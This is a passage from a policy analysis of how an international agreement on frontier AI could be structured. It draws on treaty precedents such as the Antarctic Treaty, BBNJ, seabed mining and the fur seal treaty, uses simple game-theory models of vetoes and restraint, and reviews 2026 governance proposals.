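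Van Elteren and Kleshnina also built a model of why governments let through proposals that they dislike. A government that would gain G by blocking a proposal now, and would lose L in future cooperation if it did, stands aside as long as

G ≤ β × L.

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the government cares more about the future and expects the cooperation to last. For each government *i* there is a most demanding version of the proposal that it would let pass. If x<sub>i</sub> is the strength of that version, from 0 for a text with no effect to 1 for the full proposal, the strongest version the group can adopt is

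x* = min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>).

If 28 of the 29 Consultative Parties would accept a strength of 0.8 and the other would accept only 0.3, the result is 0.3, the same as if all 29 would accept only 0.3.

Threatening to punish the reluctant state may not help. In a two-state version of the model, the responding state loses x if it accepts a proposal of strength x and c if it vetoes, so it will accept any proposal up to c. If a veto would end all useful cooperation for good, it will accept up to c × (1 + δ), where δ is the weight it gives to the next round. With c at 0.5 and δ at 0.8, the threat raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.9. But the responder knows that after a veto, the other state would do better to offer a milder proposal than to carry out the threat. The threat is credible only if the rules limit which proposals can follow a veto or penalize changing them.

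These payoffs are assumptions, because meeting records rarely show why a government stood aside. The problem would still probably arise between the United States and China. If either carried out a threat to end all cooperation on AI over one veto, both would soon have reasons to resume it.

### A vote with a right to object

The BBNJ Agreement gives its parties a way around a lone objector when they create protected areas on the high seas:

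1. The parties try to reach consensus.
2. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can declare that they have exhausted all efforts.
3. Three-quarters of those present and voting can then adopt the decision.
4. It binds every party after 120 days, except any that has objected in writing by then.

With 100 parties voting, it would take 26 parties, instead of one, to block a reserve. A party can object only on the grounds that the decision conflicts with the agreement or with the party's rights under the law of the sea, that it discriminates unjustifiably against the party, or that the party cannot practicably comply yet. The objector must then adopt measures with an equivalent effect as far as it can. The objection lapses after three years unless the party renews it.

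Nobody has used this procedure yet, but the fisheries organisation for the South Pacific has a similar one, in which a panel of experts reviews objections. In 2013 Russia objected to its treatment under a catch limit for jack mackerel. The panel agreed that the limit discriminated against Russia and recommended an alternative. The organisation handled the dispute internally, whereas Japan eventually left the whaling commission over the ban on commercial whaling.

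Before the BBNJ parties can vote on a reserve, they have to settle how their conference will work. At the last preparatory meeting, in March and April 2026, delegates agreed on steps to set up the clearing-house and a special fund. They failed to agree on the conference's rules of procedure, its financial rules or the terms of reference of its subsidiary bodies, and left these to the first conference in January 2027, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub. Belgium, Chile and China are competing to host the secretariat. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, found that most of the disputes "had nothing to do with the Ocean" and came from older quarrels between the same governments. A conference on AI would also inherit existing disputes, including those over chips and Taiwan.

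Majority voting may also discourage some states from joining. Russia distanced itself from the BBNJ text when other states adopted it in 2023, and the United States has signed it but not ratified it. Both had other objections, so the voting rule explains their positions at most in part.

A right to object would work for some AI rules and defeat the purpose of others. If one state opts out of sharing incident reports, the others can still learn from each other's reports. A marine reserve likewise protects some fish even if one country's fleet keeps fishing there. But a limit on dangerous training runs could be worthless if a state with a leading developer opted out, because that developer alone could cause a disaster and would gain an advantage over developers still bound by the limit.

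### Seabed mining outside the treaty

The United States has its own law on deep seabed mining, which it passed in 1980 as a stopgap while states were still negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention. In 1984 it reached an understanding with seven other industrialised countries to avoid overlapping claims. That understanding lost its purpose as the other seven joined the convention, leaving the United States as the only one of the eight outside it.

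President Trump's order of April 2025 revived the 1980 law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary for a permit to mine the Pacific seabed. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, changed its rules to let companies apply to explore and to mine in a single procedure, and The Metals Company filed a new application.

The Seabed Authority's claim to sole control depends on whether the common-heritage rule has become customary law. The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas for any state that has not agreed otherwise, a view most other governments reject. The convention also forbids its parties to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, so a company with such rights could have trouble processing or selling the metal in a member state. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry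 into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. Other subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and the company could lose these even if the American government has no similar stake in the system.

The dispute also suggests that concessions may not be enough to persuade a powerful state to join. The 1994 agreement guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, but the Senate never consented. The United States could likewise decline to join an AI agreement that offered it special rights. It would also be a more powerful outsider than it is in the seabed regime, because it is home to most of the leading AI developers, whereas no American company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

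### Which states an AI agreement needs

| Role | Main examples | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the leading developers | United States, China | Permission to train and release models |
| Source of advanced chips and the machines that make them | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | Supply to states that stay outside |
| Host of large data centres for foreign companies | United Arab Emirates | Power, buildings and inspectors' access |
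| Home of other developers of large models | France | A place to which restricted work could move |

An agreement to limit frontier training would achieve little without both the United States and China. The suppliers are the next most important members, because they can slow down any other state that tries to catch up. The rest of the world has less control over development but bears much of the risk. An oversight body would also need information from its markets, its specialists and the victims of incidents there.

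Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes almost all advanced logic chips but is not a member of the UN, and China regards it as part of its territory. Fisheries diplomats have dealt with the same problem because Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets. It takes part in the tuna commission for the western and central Pacific alongside China, as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI agreement could admit a "chip-producing entity" on similar terms, but China would be more reluctant to accept this because chips give Taiwan much more influence than tuna does.

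States could join the Outer Space Treaty by depositing their papers in London, Moscow or Washington, so a government that one of the three host governments did not recognise could deposit them with another. This let rival governments take on the same obligations without recognising each other.

### What governments could set aside

Export controls are the most obvious candidate for a clause like Article IV. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led body, argues that such controls reflect zero-sum thinking and leave less room for cooperation. The United States treats them as a matter of national security. The agreement could let both sides keep their views by providing that joining it or accepting an inspection does not concede that the controls are lawful or unlawful, and that neither side may cite inspection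 results in a dispute about them.

Governments could treat military AI the same way, leaving its legality for other talks while they agreed on rules for civilian developers. But exempting military AI would let a state move a prohibited training run into a classified building.

An agreement cannot set aside the competition over who leads in AI as Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets aside territorial claims. Article IV works because a claim to territory is a matter of law, so a treaty can deny a new station any legal effect on it, whereas no clause can cancel the advantage of a more capable model. If China trained one while an agreement was in force, it would keep the advantage after the agreement ended. A government that feared this would want limits on what others could build in the meantime, which would demand far more of the parties than a freeze on legal claims.

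### Whether hosting developers should earn a vote

Copying Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty would give decision rights to states with substantial frontier AI development. Those governments can enforce the rules, and they are unlikely to accept limits that outsiders impose on their companies. But research in Antarctica serves the treaty's purpose, while training a frontier model creates the risk that an AI agreement is meant to control. The rule would also give governments another reason to want a frontier developer of their own, and it would leave most of the people an accident could harm unrepresented.

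Work on oversight would be a closer equivalent of Antarctic research. A state could earn a vote by running a qualified testing institute, supplying inspectors or investigating incidents, and could work through another country's institute, as the Netherlands worked from a Polish station. Singapore or Kenya could then qualify without having a frontier developer. Article IX's condition that the work continue is worth keeping, but compliance needs independent review, since the Antarctic parties have never taken decision rights away from a state for doing too little research.

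The Seabed Authority offers a way to give the developers' home states extra weight without giving each a veto. Its 36-member council includes three groups of four members each: major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major land-based producers. The developing countries on the council form a fourth group. If consensus fails, a decision of substance normally needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any one group can block it. Under the same rule, if an AI body had a four-member group of states that host leading developers, three of them could block a decision but one could not.

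Neither Washington nor Beijing would find group voting attractive, since each might fear that the other would line up the smaller members against it. They would probably insist on individual vetoes over limits on training, but might accept group voting on matters such as testing methods and the format of incident reports.

### Proposals for AI institutions in late 2026

In September, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Finland and Norway, which is on the Finnish president's website. It asks companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability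 thresholds.

The signatories at launch included the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States, China or the United Kingdom. This gives the group some influence over supply and a good claim to speak for states without frontier developers, but almost no direct authority over the leading developers. The call leaves open who would vote in the new institution and what would happen after it convened states. In a separate pledge that followed on 9 November, governments, researchers and several of the largest AI companies promised to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings when something serious goes wrong (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

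Britain wants to work through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
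- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20's membership is both the proposal's main advantage and its main problem. G20 statements need consensus and are not binding. In September the group's ministers adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing such technologies while allowing for international discussion. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Britain would have about a year to persuade the same governments to accept outside checks instead of defending national control. A general statement that humans should stay in control looks achievable, but a right for foreign experts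 to examine American or Chinese models looks much less likely.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Lowy Institute article, presents the proposal as state-led multilateralism, in contrast to the American network of trusted allies. Such an organisation could appeal to developing countries that want access to the technology and a voice in the rules. It would have trouble overseeing frontier AI, because the United States is unlikely to let a body under Chinese leadership examine its developers.

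Two American law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each of the two rivals. In Part II, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, they add that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

Whether restraint is rational depends on how a government ranks the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other side holds back at 3, a race at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side keeps its word, restraint is the better choice when

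4*q* ≥ 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be at least two-thirds. Inspections could raise *q* that far. If the government instead valued winning the race alone at 5, the inequality would have no solution for any possible *q*, and racing would always look better. The government would then need a penalty for cheating or a different view of the danger, as well as inspections. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, think that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. That is plausible for a government with the first set of preferences, but much less so for one with the second.

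Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing and reporting that Finland and Norway want but is wary of a central institution. He points out that no single body runs the internet. One organisation writes technical standards and others allocate addresses, all through common procedures. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, response teams appeared in many countries and sectors, and in 1990 they formed a forum to share what they learned. Komaitis would build up AI testing institutes the same way, with common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might find risks in local languages or public services that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss.

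Komaitis's network would be quicker to build than a treaty organisation, and no single state could block it. But internet security teams share information largely because each needs the others' warnings, while AI developers often gain by keeping such warnings to themselves. He acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Testers in fifty countries would still depend on a few companies and their home governments for access to the most important models. The network could supply the evidence for an agreement between those governments, but could not replace the agreement.

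These efforts may well continue side by side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a view among scholars that AI governance may grow into a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, as ocean governance did.

### The case for a small club

A few governments can negotiate faster than 190, and only a few host leading developers. The best precedent for a small group agreeing to demanding limits comes from the North Pacific. By 1911 hunters had reduced the fur seals that breed on the Pribilof Islands, off Alaska, to fewer than 250,000. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban hunting seals at sea. Hunting continued on the breeding islands, where it was easier to control. The United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of the skins they took there to Japan and another 15 percent to Canada.

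The arrangement lasted three decades, until Japan withdrew shortly before its war with the United States. The Pribilof herd grew to more than a million seals by 1940. Unlike the space treaties of the 1960s, the arrangement required governments to end a profitable business, so it is good evidence against the sceptics' view that states comply only with undemanding agreements.

Members of the fur seal treaty could pay for its ban on hunting at sea from the gains it produced, because hunting on land wasted fewer seals and let the herd recover. Preventing an AI disaster brings in no money to share, so compensation would have to take another form, such as access to the most capable models for states that agree not to train their own. The four governments could also control the ships and the market that sealing needed, whereas a developer outside an AI agreement could build on open-weight models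 that anyone can download.

Which states join matters more than how many. A US-led partnership of allies, one of four designs in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would be easier to negotiate than an agreement with China but would leave out one of the two states it most needs to restrain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies, but a Huxiu digest notes that governments would have to decide whether countries such as Turkey and India qualify. The digest also argues that regional groups like ASEAN can turn shared positions into binding trade terms faster than global talks can. That may well be true for rules on deepfakes or data, but no ASEAN member hosts a leading frontier developer.

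### The case for universal membership

AI could harm people in every country, and states that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to enforce them. A developer could also move to a state outside the club to avoid its rules. This becomes more likely as training gets cheaper, because more states will be able to host a dangerous run.

The Law of the Sea Convention is the best precedent for attracting a broad membership. Its parties include major naval powers, small islands and landlocked countries, and negotiators won them over by trading concessions across issues. Coastal states got their 200-mile zones, naval powers kept passage through international straits, and developing countries got a share in the seabed. The convention allows almost no reservations, so a state could not join and opt out of the parts it disliked. An AI agreement could offer states access to models, computing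 power and testing expertise in return for a promise not to host prohibited training. Finland and Norway have already called on governments to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force, and the United States stayed out because it objected to the rules on seabed mining. Frontier AI would be very different after half that time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, a universal treaty might come too late to prevent the first disaster, but governments could expand a smaller agreement if one were already in place.

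For limits on training, it is better to start with a small group that includes both the United States and China. For incident reports and access to testing, universal membership makes more sense from the start, because each additional member helps and a missing one does little damage. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement shows how to open a small group to others. States with a real interest in a fishery may join the organisation that manages it, and only states that join or follow its rules may fish there.

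A club of states overseeing AI could offer advanced chips and early warnings to any state that accepted its inspections. It should set its entry conditions in advance and have a technical body check whether applicants meet them. If members had to agree unanimously on each applicant, as under the Antarctic Treaty, a rival could keep out a qualified state over an unrelated war.
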